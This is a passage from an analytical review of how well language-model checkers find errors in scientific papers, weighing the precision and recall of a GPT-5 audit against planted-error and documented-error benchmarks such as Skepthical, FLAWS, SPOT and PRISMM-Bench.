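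That last figure is weak evidence about the papers, because language models asked to find errors nearly always report some. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models whether articles from eight journals contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for more than 90% of the articles in six of the journals. The answer depended much more on the model than on the journal. A brief manual check found some of the claimed errors to be wrong, some real but trivial, and others plausible. Those models are weaker than GPT-5 and had no second pass, but the result shows why a count of flags should be reported with a measure of precision.

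Most flags in the GPT-5 audit also have little to do with internal consistency. Mathematics and formulas accounted for 54.0%, explanations and definitions in the text for 31.4%, tables and figures for 9.3% (about 0.43 flags per paper), and cross-references for 5.3%. The sorting rules put a flag under tables and figures whenever it fitted more than one category, so they do not explain that category's small share.

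Some of the errors that Bianchi and colleagues describe are contradictions within a paper, while others may be detectable only with outside knowledge. One paper gave the number of optimisation steps as 500 in its text and 1,000 in a table. Another discussed the four panels of Figure 7, but the panels were in Figure 2. A third gave the wrong derivative for a standard formula, which conflicts with calculus but not necessarily with anything else in the paper. A fourth gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of sentences or words, when it has about 0.3 million. GPT-5 had no search tool, so the true size must have come from its training.

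Some of the mathematical errors were serious. In a paper on optimal control, one invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results. In another, on graph neural networks, a human reviewer constructed a counterexample to the theorem. These errors matter more than a wrong number of steps, and none of the arithmetic tests could have found them.

### How many flags were right

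Bianchi and colleagues measured precision by checking all 316 flags in 60 papers. They judged 263 to be real mistakes, a precision of 83.2%, so about one flag in six was false.

Many false flags came from the conversion of PDFs to text. In one paper, the conversion lost a square root sign, so a correct rate of 1/√n became 1/n, which GPT-5 flagged as wrong. In another, indentation showed which condition an "else" in the pseudocode belonged to, but the checker attached it to the wrong one. Bianchi and colleagues found conversion errors fairly easy to recognise from the checker's explanations. Unusual notation also led to false flags. One paper clearly defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but GPT-5 interpreted it as something else, perhaps because other papers use that letter differently.

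The results section describes the 60 papers as randomly selected, but according to the methods section the researchers drew them only from the roughly 27% of the 2,500 papers that had at least one flag marked substantive. If the 60 papers were typical of that group, the group accounts for roughly 31% of all flags. Nobody checked the flags in papers without a substantive flag, where precision could be higher or lower. It would be lower if papers with a substantive flag contain more errors, and higher if those papers have complicated layouts that the software misread. If precision were 60% in the papers without a substantive flag, it would be about 67% overall.

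The researchers judged their own checker's flags, so they had an interest in its doing well. They had the expertise to follow the proofs, and their published examples are convincing. But they report no test of how often two of them, working separately, agreed that a flag was real. They do report that GPT-5 and the human reviewers disagreed about which of the 263 confirmed mistakes were substantive. GPT-5 classed 76 as substantive and the reviewers 86, with 62 in common.

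### From flags to errors

To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues took five of their own papers, made three copies of each, planted six errors in every copy, and ran the checker three times on all 15 copies. On average it found 60.0% of the 90 errors. Recall was 66.7% for mathematics, 61.9% for tables and figures, 55.9% for text and 53.8% for cross-references. The result for tables and figures rests on few cases, because with three runs per copy, the published percentages can all be right only if at most 21 of the planted errors were in tables or figures.

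With both precision and recall, it is possible to estimate the true number of mistakes. Of 4.66 flags per paper, 83.2% are real, which leaves 3.88. If those are only 60% of the mistakes in the paper, the total is

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper.

Bianchi and colleagues do not make this calculation, but they suggest that their count may be conservative because the checker misses mistakes. That holds only if it misses more mistakes than it invents, which is another way of saying that recall is lower than precision. The estimate moves a great deal when either figure changes:

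| Precision | Recall 40% | Recall 60% | Recall 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.0 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 83.2% | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.8 |

Recall is the weaker of the two inputs. It was measured on only 90 errors, all from five papers, and with that few errors chance alone could move it by about ten percentage points in either direction. More importantly, it measures only how well the checker finds errors its developers thought to plant. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and acknowledges that nobody knows how such errors compare with those in real papers. Authors and reviewers have already removed the most obvious mistakes from published papers, so the remaining ones may be harder to find than planted ones. In that case, recall would be below 60% and the true total above 6.5.

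Recall also differs between sets of planted errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Skepthical found 76.7% of 180 errors planted in machine-learning papers, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81.1%. The newer systems may be better than the GPT-5 checker, or the errors may have been easier to find. Either way, recall on one set of errors doesn't reliably predict recall on another.

Another problem is that precision was measured on papers with a substantive flag and recall on papers by the checker's developers, but the calculation applies both to the full sample. So 6.5 is a rough indication that the true number is probably several mistakes per paper, most of them minor. Internal inconsistencies make up an unknown and probably much smaller part of that total.

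### Whether papers are getting worse

The rise in flags over time is the finding most relevant to the growth of AI research. Flags per NeurIPS paper increased by 55% in four years. That is a rise of 2.1 flags, which is too large to be explained by chance. The overall standard error of 0.04 implies that papers typically differ from the average by about two flags, so a yearly average from 100 papers should be accurate to within about 0.4. TMLR's rise of 0.5 is much less certain.

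Flags per paper can rise without authors becoming more careless, because longer papers have more room for mistakes. NeurIPS began requiring authors to put appendices in the main file in 2024–25, so the checker had more text to check. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages of each paper, roughly the main text. The average number of flags and the share of papers with a substantive flag still rose.

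This control shows that the appendices are not the whole explanation. It does not cover ICLR or TMLR, and ten pages in 2025 may hold more equations, tables and experiments than ten pages in 2021. Statcheck's developers divided the number of errors by the number of p-values and found that this rate had not risen. The GPT-5 audit has no comparable rate because nobody counted the formulas and claims that could have been wrong.

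The checker's accuracy may also have changed between years. Bianchi and colleagues left out NeurIPS papers from before 2021 because differences in the PDFs could cause more reading errors, but they give no precision for individual years. If precision was 83.2% in 2021, that year's 3.8 flags represented 3.2 real mistakes. Precision would then have had to fall to 54% for the same number of detectable mistakes to produce 5.9 flags in 2025. A fall that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. A shift towards topics with more mathematics would have a similar effect, since mathematics produces over half of the flags.

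The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an automated audit of 50 survey papers on language models, reported that 17.0% of the surveys' citations could not be traced to any existing work, and largely blamed AI-written references. Repeating the audit with the reference lists in the surveys' source files showed that these figures came from mistakes in the first audit, and the new version corrects those figures.

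Bianchi and colleagues suggest that rapid growth and deadline pressure leave authors and reviewers less time to catch mistakes. This explanation is plausible, since submissions to ICLR rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026, but their audit does not test it. Checking a random sample of flags from each year, without telling the checkers the year, would show whether the rise in errors is real. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a check, or any other replication or detailed critique of the audit.

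### A wrong percentage in the audit's abstract

*To Err Is Human* contains an inconsistency of the kind it set out to find. Its abstract says that the checker can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. The body of the paper gives the counts behind this figure:

| Step | Count |
|---|---|
| Confirmed mistakes examined | 240 |
| Mistakes with a proposed fix | 207 |
| Proposed fixes that were correct | 157 |

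The checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were correct. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, or 65.4% of all the mistakes. The abstract incorrectly describes the 75.8% as a share of all the mistakes, though the numbers in the body of the paper are correct.

This error does not affect the estimates of how many mistakes papers contain, but it matters to an author who wants to use the checker for corrections. At the measured rates, 100 flags would include about 83 real mistakes and 17 false alarms. The checker would propose a correct fix for about 54 of the real mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues assessed fixes only for confirmed mistakes, so they did not measure how often the checker proposes a "correction" for a passage that was already right.

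## Experiments with planted errors

To measure a checker's recall, researchers can plant an error in a real paper, run the checker on the altered copy and see whether any of its flags describes the error. They can also run it on the original to estimate how many of its flags are false.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* includes a typical case. An astrophysics paper described a method that was about 200 times faster than the old one and cut a computation from about 13 hours to 4 minutes. The researchers changed the 4 to a 6. Going from 13 hours to 6 minutes is only a 130-fold speedup, so the altered sentence contradicts itself, and a checker that doesn't flag it has missed a known error.

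Researchers who plant errors know the answers in advance, so they can compare many checkers on the same errors. But planted errors may not resemble real ones. Researchers usually change one number and leave the rest of the paper as it was, so the wrong value often conflicts with the correct value elsewhere in the paper. By contrast, an author who averages the wrong column of a spreadsheet may copy the result into the abstract, the table and the text, so that all three agree. Researchers also choose how many errors of each kind to plant, and a different mix would give a different overall recall.

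In large experiments, language models also write the errors, and some of those errors may be impossible to find. One edit in the same benchmark reduced the number of galaxies in a table row from 47,279 to 47,269. The edit was meant to contradict the abstract, but the abstract gives a total of about 290,000, which is too rough to reveal a difference of ten. Unless the paper also prints an exact total, even a perfect checker would miss the error.

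The unaltered copies are real papers with errors of their own, so a flag on one of them may be correct. Someone has to judge each flag without a list of known errors to check it against.

### Thirty preprints and 357 errors

The developers of the AI reviewer Skepthical ran the most detailed of these experiments on numerical errors. They used 15 astrophysics preprints submitted on 22 April 2026 and 15 machine-learning preprints submitted on 15 July 2026, none longer than 20 pages. The training data of every model tested ends before both dates.

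The developers made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy had one numerical error, one mathematical error, one misstatement of a cited work and one "general" error, which could be anything from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the body. Across the three copies, each type appeared once as a subtle error, once as a clear one and once as a blatant one. A subtle numerical error might change the second decimal place, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to 115%. Each paper therefore had 12 errors, except one with too few equations for its three mathematical errors, which brought the total to 357.

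Twelve systems reviewed the papers. Eight came from running three single models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Claude Code, which ran on Opus 4.7, with each of two prompts. One prompt was a one-sentence request for a referee report, and the other was Skepthical's full instructions. The remaining four systems were Skepthical itself and three reviewers from other groups, one of which reviewed only the astrophysics papers.

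| System | Numerical errors caught, astrophysics | Numerical errors caught, machine learning | All errors caught, astrophysics | All errors caught, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 80.0% | 91.1% | 70.6% | 76.7% |
| Claude Code, full instructions | 91.1% | 86.7% | 61.0% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5, full instructions | 79.5% | 91.1% | 61.3% | 81.1% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 80.0% | 80.0% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
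| Claude Opus 4.7, full instructions | 79.1% | 84.4% | 53.3% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 55.8% | 55.6% | 36.7% | 43.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full instructions | 57.8% | 57.8% | 37.3% | 51.1% |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 53.3% | – | 40.7% | – |
| Claude Code, one sentence | 42.2% | 42.2% | 28.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 13.3% | 4.4% | 11.9% | 11.1% |
| PaperAudit-Bench detector | 6.7% | 4.4% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
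| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 1.7% |

The best systems caught 80% to 91% of the numerical errors. Their totals are lower mainly because they caught fewer of the citation errors. Skepthical caught 46.7% of these in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 26.7%. Most citation errors can't be found by comparing a paper with itself, so the numerical columns are a better measure of consistency checking. Each field has only 45 numerical errors, so the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way. The results can therefore distinguish the best systems from the worst, but they can't rank the best ones.

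Averages also hide how much detection depends on the size of an error. With the one-sentence request, GPT-5.5 caught every blatant numerical error in both fields but only 42% of the subtle ones in astrophysics and 47% in machine learning.

Contradictions in words were harder to find than typos. The subtle general errors were typos and other cosmetic slips. Excluding the two weakest systems, the systems caught an average of 54% of these in astrophysics and 71% in machine learning. The middle level included methods that contradict the results, references to the wrong figure and mentions of evidence that appears nowhere in the paper. The same systems caught an average of 41% of these in astrophysics and 45% in machine learning.

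Two good checkers can miss different errors. Of the 45 numerical errors in astrophysics, Skepthical caught 36 and Claude Code caught 41. The correlation between their results was only 0.04, which, given those totals, implies that they missed exactly one error in common. Together they caught the other 44.

### Instructions and code

Skepthical's full instructions are 5,946 words long. To test how much the length matters, the developers also wrote a 471-word version that names the kinds of problem to look for and gives a brief example of each. The next table shows recall for numerical errors in the astrophysics papers, with the percentage of flags of all types that were false in brackets.

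| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 55.8% (1.0%) | 80.0% (8.7%) | 13.3% (7.0%) |
| 471 words | 86.7% (19.3%) | 88.9% (17.1%) | 28.9% (27.3%) |
| 5,946 words | 79.1% (5.2%) | 79.5% (3.4%) | 57.8% (5.6%) |

Models found many more errors when told what to look for. In the machine-learning papers, the short list raised Gemini's numerical recall from 4.4% to 64.4% and GPT-5.5's to 95.6%, the highest numerical score in the benchmark. A model that misses an error when asked for a general review may therefore still be able to find it.

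The longer instructions gave lower numerical recall than the short list in four of the six combinations of model and field. In astrophysics they reduced the share of false flags from 17–27% to 3–6%, but in machine learning the two versions produced similar shares. Most of the short list's extra false flags concerned mathematics, so someone who wants only the numbers checked might lose little by using the short list.

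The ability to run code helped less consistently. The cleanest comparison is between Claude Opus 4.7 alone and Claude Code, which runs the same model with tools. Tools raised numerical recall by 12 points in astrophysics and 2 in machine learning with the full instructions, and by 2 and 12 points with the short list. A gain of 2 points is only one more error found, so the size of the benefit is unclear. With the one-sentence request, Claude Code did worse than the model alone. Code may also prevent some false flags. With the full instructions, Claude Code's false-flag share was 3.5% in astrophysics and 6.8% in machine learning, compared with 5.2% and 11.5% for the model alone.

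Skepthical's advantage is also mostly a lower share of false flags. GPT-5.5 with the short list caught 68.9% of all errors in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's 70.6% and 76.7%. But its false-flag shares were 17.1% and 21.4%, versus 2.8% and 4.0% for Skepthical. A Skepthical review cost $2.41 in astrophysics, compared with an average of $0.55 for a single model with the full instructions.

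### How far to trust the false-flag shares

Skepthical's 2.8% (three false flags out of 106) and the 17% that human reviewers found for the GPT-5 checker measure different things. In the Skepthical benchmark, a model first selected the definite claims of error from each review and left out the tentative ones. Judges then sorted the selected claims into confirmed, false and ambiguous, and the 2.8% counts only those they considered clearly false. The remaining 97.2% includes ambiguous flags, so it is not the checker's precision.

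Mathematical flags were by far the least reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Mathematical flags made up half of all false flags in both fields. The paper gives no such share for numerical flags.

The 67% is hard to reconcile with the human check of the GPT-5 audit, in which 54% of the flags concerned mathematics. If two thirds of those had been false, precision could not have exceeded 64%, even with every other flag correct, but Bianchi and colleagues measured 83%. Their checker reviewed its own flags before reporting them, which may explain part of the gap. The judging method may also explain part of it, because the Skepthical benchmark used Skepthical's own mathematics module to decide which mathematical flags were false. If that module made a mistake, it would mark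 another checker's correct flag as false. It could also accept a false flag from Skepthical, since some of Skepthical's flags came from the same module.

For general issues, three models with access to the paper judged each flag, and their verdicts often differed. The correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. No human checked any of the verdicts on false flags.

The judgements on recall are more reliable, because the judges knew what the planted error was and only had to look for it in the review. Three models from different companies voted on each error, and the correlations between their votes were at least 0.90. The developers also tested whether judges favoured reviews written by models from their own company, and found no sign of it.

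One of the developers then repeated the panel's work on a randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without knowing the panel's verdicts or which system had written which review. Their verdicts agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In all five disagreements, the panel counted a detection that the developer rejected, giving totals of 46 and 41. If the panel overcounted by the same proportion on every astrophysics paper, Skepthical's recall in that field would be about 63% instead of 70.6%. One paper and one annotator are too few to justify this correction, but the result suggests that the panel may overcount detections.

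### Why other benchmarks give different scores

A similar experiment a year earlier produced much lower scores. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 713 altered copies of papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The best model, GPT-5, found the planted error in 39.1% of them, but it found 60% of the 90 errors that Bianchi and colleagues planted in their own papers. The choice of errors probably explains much of the difference.

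The errors in FLAWS were designed to be hard to find. A model listed a paper's central claims and wrote an error to undermine each one. It sometimes changed several passages to keep the paper coherent, which removed the surface contradictions that a consistency check looks for. The model then discarded the errors it rated as easy and tried to find the rest, and the researchers kept only those it missed. GPT-5 found 726 of 1,358 errors in that test. Of the 9,154 errors GPT-5 wrote, 468 remained after every step. A model's score on these errors is therefore a poor measure of how many ordinary errors it would catch.

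In FLAWS, each model could name up to ten suspicious passages, in order of importance, and succeeded if one of them matched the planted error. GPT-5's recall was 9.0% when only its first choice counted, 19.2% with three choices and 39.1% with ten. Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro grew from 3.5 percentage points with three choices to 19.3 with ten. Much of that lead came from longer lists, since GPT-5 typically named nine passages and Gemini four. FLAWS did not measure how many of the other passages were false flags.

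Human annotators agreed with each other in 253 of the 285 cases they examined, and the automatic scoring differed from their verdict in only seven of those 253. The annotators also judged 110 of 118 planted errors to be valid.

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a less direct measure. In their experiment, as Xi and colleagues describe it, they planted faulty reasoning in papers and asked language models for ordinary reviews. A small classifier then measured whether the reviews of the altered papers focused more on soundness than those of the originals. Dycke and Gurevych concluded that automatic reviewers fail to detect faulty reasoning. Comparing each review with one of the original paper helps avoid counting complaints that a model would have made anyway. But a review could point out the planted flaw without focusing more on soundness overall, and the models were not asked to find errors. Xi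 and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled to find planted flaws when asked to review 13 papers but did better when asked to look for errors.

Newer models with better instructions have since done well on faulty reasoning too. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted altered equations, false claims, faulty reasoning and errors of design or analysis in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of them when it read each paper in one pass, and 71.6% inside OpenAIReview, a program that goes through a paper passage by passage and keeps a running summary of its definitions, equations and claims. The largest gains were on errors in prose, such as faulty reasoning, where recall rose from 36.8% to 68.4%. Detection of altered equations improved less, perhaps because a reader can often spot them without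 remembering distant parts of the paper. The program comes from a laboratory at the University of Chicago, where three of the four researchers work, so this is another test by people with an interest in the result.

Small models trained for reviewing have done poorly. PaperAudit-Bench, by Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026), is a planted-error benchmark for machine-learning papers that comes with a detector built on a 14-billion-parameter model. That detector caught five of the 90 numerical errors in the Skepthical benchmark. It scored low even in machine learning, the field it was trained on, which suggests that unfamiliar subject matter was not the main problem.

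Litvak's experiment with psychology papers shows that results depend strongly on how difficult the researcher makes the test. Models caught nearly all of the errors in his first version, so he made it harder, partly by deleting information instead of changing it. The final version had 100 errors in ten papers. GPT-5.5 caught 71 of them, and all the systems he tried together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all deletions. In one paper, he had removed the statements about preregistration and about whether the authors had reported every measure. Such a deletion leaves no contradiction in the paper, so a consistency check could not find it.

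Pooling different models also raised recall in the test by Nguyen and colleagues, where six models inside OpenAIReview together caught 83.3% of the planted errors. But pooling also adds false flags. Litvak did not check the other comments the systems made, and GPT-5.5 alone made 512 in its best run. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit seems to come from using different models.

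### A comparison with human reviewers

None of these experiments shows how many of the errors a human reviewer would have caught. A medical preprint from October 2026, by a team under Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California, compares language models with human reviewers. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), the team tested 15 models on two sets of papers about clinical trials. The first set came from an earlier experiment in which 607 human reviewers had looked for planted errors. The second consisted of randomised trials published in 2026, with the same 14 types of error planted in them. Using recent trials reduced the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, compared each review with a fixed answer key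 without knowing who had written the review.

The human reviewers had caught about 27% of the errors. Geekweek Interia's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish report on the same preprint, says the models caught between 53% and 96%. Claude Opus 5.5 caught the most, with 96% overall and 99% in the newer papers. GPT-6.1 Sol caught 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%. Гоменюк gives the range as 53% to 99%, apparently using the newer papers for the upper end. On average, the models took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes per paper.

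Memorisation probably doesn't explain the top score, since Opus 5.5 did at least as well on the new papers as on the old ones. Low human recall is also plausible, since *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* cites an experiment, possibly the same one, in which reviewers found an average of three out of nine serious errors in trial manuscripts, and nearly a quarter found one or none.

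Still, the human reviewers and the models were tested under different conditions. The human results date from 2008, and Geekweek Interia reports that the reviewers assessed three papers without knowing that they contained planted errors. A human reviewer who finds that a trial was badly randomised may recommend rejection and stop listing faults, whereas a model can list every fault it finds and so score higher against the answer key. A fairer test would give today's reviewers the same papers and the same instructions as the models.

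The errors also differ from those in the Skepthical benchmark. They concern how researchers ran a trial, such as biased assignment of patients to groups or a missing ethical approval, and a paper can have either fault without contradicting itself. The 96% is therefore weak evidence of how well the newest models find inconsistent numbers, and the 27% does not show how well people find them. Neither news report gives a false-flag share, so it is unclear how many unfounded criticisms an editor would have to read to benefit from the higher recall.

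## Tests on errors that reviewers and corrections had documented

Researchers can also test checkers on naturally occurring errors that a reviewer, a correction or a retraction later documented. Scores on these have been much lower than on planted errors. The best systems in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* caught 80% to 91% of the planted numerical errors, while the best model in a 2025 test caught 21% of the documented errors. But the two tests also differed in their models, kinds of error and instructions, all of which affect the score.

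### Errors that led to corrections and retractions

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, built a benchmark called SPOT from 91 errors in 83 papers. They looked for candidate errors on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, usually anonymously, and in authors' notes on papers withdrawn from arXiv. They kept an error only if the paper's authors had admitted it and a reader could find it without outside data or other papers. Fifty-nine errors led to a correction and 32 to a retraction.

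SPOT tests error-finding in general more than consistency checking, because only 18 of its 91 errors are mismatches between values in the text, tables and figures. Of the rest, 37 are faulty equations or proofs, 27 are duplicated or manipulated images, and nine concern statistics, materials or experimental set-up.

Each model received a paper's text and images and had to list every error with its location. A reported error counted as correct if its location matched that of a documented error and a second model judged that it described the same fault. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came second with 10.1% and 3.1%, and none of the other eight models found more than 6.0% of the errors. The same year, *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv, and o3 again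 did best.

These scores imply that o3 raised about 315 flags, or 3.8 per paper. Running it four times raised the share of errors found to 37.8%, but a reader would then have had about 15 flags per paper to check. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the faulty equations and proofs and none of the duplicated images. It must therefore have found about 11, or roughly 40%, of the remaining 27 errors, which include the 18 mismatched values.

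Newer models do better, at least on proofs. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) retested 29 of the equation and proof errors, from 26 papers in mathematics and computer science. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 (55.2%) in a single pass. Google's tool, which runs on the same model, found 26 (89.7%). It divides a paper into parts, spends more computing time on the difficult ones, and merges the results. In one mathematics paper, the single pass accepted a false claim, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

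Jayaram and colleagues list 21.1% as the earlier record, but that is o3's recall on all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. o3 probably did better on equations and proofs alone. They acknowledge that their grading also accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, while the original grading did not. The progress from o3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore probably smaller than the difference between the two figures. The tool's advantage over the single pass is better supported, because both used the same model, errors and grading, and one of the researchers checked every grade. Jayaram and colleagues give no precision for the tool or the single pass, and they did not retest the 18 mismatched values.

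### Inconsistencies that reviewers had pointed out

*PRISMM-Bench* is closer to consistency checking, because all of its 384 items are inconsistencies. The researchers started with 18,009 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR in 2024 and 2025. A language model picked out 6,056 possible inconsistencies, and people checked these against the papers and kept the ones they could confirm. The researchers used only rejected or withdrawn papers whose authors had not replied to the reviews, because authors who reply have usually corrected the problem by the final version. Contradictions within a single figure make up 23.7% of the items, and mismatches between a figure and the text make up 21.9%. The researchers report that reviewers flagged at least one such inconsistency in 17.0% of ICLR 2025 submissions.

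The benchmark has three multiple-choice tasks, each with four options:

- **Identification:** say what is inconsistent.
- **Remedy:** choose the change that would fix it.
- **Matching:** given one of two conflicting figures or tables, pick the other.

For the first two tasks, the models received only the conflicting parts, the full pages containing them, or the whole paper. The table shows the three best models from different developers. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

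| Task and material | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GLM 4.5V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification, conflicting parts | 63.8% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| Identification, full pages | 58.1% | 54.7% | 45.8% |
| Identification, whole paper | 46.9% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| Remedy, conflicting parts | 54.4% | 61.2% | 43.2% |
| Remedy, full pages | 51.0% | 51.8% | 35.9% |
| Remedy, whole paper | 41.1% | 36.7% | 33.1% |
| Matching | 70.3% | 66.7% | 52.1% |
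| Average | 53.9% | 52.8% | 42.6% |

The averages for all 21 models ranged from 27.8% to 53.9%. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. The drop in scores when models are given the whole paper instead of only the conflicting parts is more informative, since a checker normally has to work with the whole paper.

Even these scores overstate how well the models can find inconsistencies, because the question stated that there was one and one of the options described it. The wording of the options also gave clues. When the options were ordinary sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 61.2% of the inconsistencies without seeing any of the paper. The researchers therefore rewrote the options in a uniform format, which reduced this to 37.8%. With the whole paper, it scored only two points higher, at 39.8%. Poor legibility may have contributed,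 since the models received each paper as five images, each showing several pages in a grid.

Eight experienced computer scientists also answered ten identification questions each, with the options written as ordinary sentences. They got 77.5% right when they saw the conflicting parts and 65.0% when they had the whole paper. They got 27.5% right with neither, so the wording that helped the models was of little use to people. With 40 answers for each kind of material, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points.

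### Noticing a figure and verifying it

A checker working on a new paper has no list of options and doesn't know whether there is an error. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this situation by having six models review 31 manuscripts from PRISMM-Bench. They instructed the models to review each paper critically without assuming that it contained an error. Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.4, which was also one of the six reviewers, then graded the 1,445 reviews against the documented inconsistencies without being told which model had written each review.

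| What the review did | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Did not mention the flawed figure or table | 39.4% |
| Mentioned it without raising a concern | 34.2% |
| Raised a concern that the graders did not accept | 23.2% |
| Diagnosed the contradiction, according to the graders | 3.3% |

Overall, 60.6% of the reviews mentioned the flawed figure or table, but this doesn't show that the models noticed anything wrong. In the 25 manuscripts with a similar, unflawed figure or table nearby, reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and the unflawed one 53.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

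In one manuscript, a figure's caption says that the third of three set-ups takes text as its input, but the diagram has an arrow leading from a photograph into that set-up. A model can summarise the diagram correctly without comparing the arrow with the caption. To verify the figure, it has to pick out the arrow, find the statement that the arrow should agree with, and check whether both can be true.

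In the separate run, telling models which figure was flawed raised accepted diagnoses from 4.3% to 20.4%. The share of reviews that raised any concern about the figure rose much more, from 19.9% to 82.3%, so the models usually criticised the figure, but mostly for the wrong reason. Among the near misses, the share that discussed the right part of the figure but described a different conflict rose from 9.8% to 41.8%.

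Accepted diagnoses stayed at 4.8% when the models made their own shortlists of figures, which usually missed the flawed one. This may be because the models had to rank figures by their importance to the paper's claims, and an important figure is not necessarily a doubtful one. Finding the right figure was only part of the difficulty, since the graders accepted only 6.3% of the reviews even when the flawed figure was on the list. For 14 manuscripts, Zhang and colleagues also supplied the flawed part of the figure next to the statement it contradicted, and the graders accepted 15.5% of the reviews.

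The true rates are probably lower still, because the two researchers who audited a sample both confirmed only 10 of the 19 accepted diagnoses they could judge. If the same proportion held for all 47 accepted diagnoses, the 3.3% would fall to about 1.7%. Nobody audited the separate run, but the same correction would reduce its 20.4% to about 11%.

The averages understate what the better models could do. Three of the six (GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) are small models, and all three GPT models had little time to reason. Newer versions have also replaced the larger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 accepted diagnoses. When the prompt named the figure, the graders accepted 45.2% of its reviews, compared with 35.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for GPT-5 nano, though each percentage is based on only 31 reviews.

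Some of the documented inconsistencies are also debatable. In one manuscript, which accounts for 10 of the 47 accepted diagnoses, a table and a figure rank sets of features differently. The table ranks them by how often a search selected them and the figure by how well systems trained on them performed, so both rankings could be right. Zhang and colleagues class 18 of the 31 cases as disputes over interpretation and 13 as literal mismatches. The acceptance rate was 4.9% for the literal mismatches and 2.0% for the disputes.

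### Why the scores are so low

Many of the documented errors involve figures, which models read less reliably than text. In 20 of Zhang and colleagues' manuscripts, the contradiction was visible only in the figure. None of the 120 reviews based on the text alone diagnosed it, and reviews given the rendered pages did so only 1.7% of the time. In the other 11 manuscripts, the text also stated the relevant evidence, and the rate was 9.1%. Similarly, on SPOT, o3's recall was about 35% on 48 cases that a reader could detect without the figures, but 21.1% on the whole set. Models also have difficulty spotting manipulated images. The best model scored 56% on *THEMIS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on detecting fraud in papers.

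A model's performance also depends on the format in which it receives a paper. *Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to find errors in papers supplied as page images or as extracted text. Some of the errors came from reviews of rejected papers, and a language model wrote the rest. On a 100-point scale that also rewards correct evidence and reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.6 with images and 30.3 with text. But for errors in calculations and formulas, GPT-5 scored 13.8 with images and 4.7 with text, because text extraction often garbles formulas and tables.

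Figures explain only part of the gap, since 9.1% is still far below the 80% or more that the best systems achieved on planted numerical errors. The task also matters, because reviewing systems miss most planted errors too when asked to write an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested several such systems on 115 papers, each with one planted error in a finding, result or conclusion. Three systems built on a model with 397 billion parameters mentioned 15% to 21% of the errors, and the paper's own system mentioned 27%. Many of the errors it missed were numerical inconsistencies. It had recorded some of the other missed errors in its working notes but left them out of the review.

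A general instruction to check for contradictions was not enough to fix this in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. The acceptance rate went from 4.3% to 7.0%, or from 20.4% to 17.2% when the prompt also named the figure, and chance could explain either change. More specific procedures have helped more. Google's tool found ten more of the SPOT errors than a single pass by the same model. In the planted-error test by Nguyen and colleagues, going through each paper passage by passage raised the recall of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, by 24.8 percentage points. But the request can't explain o3's low score on SPOT, because o3 was explicitly asked to list errors.

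A third possible reason is that documented errors, unlike planted ones, had already gone unnoticed by their authors, and those in SPOT were still there when the paper became public. They aren't the hardest errors to find, though, because somebody did eventually find them.

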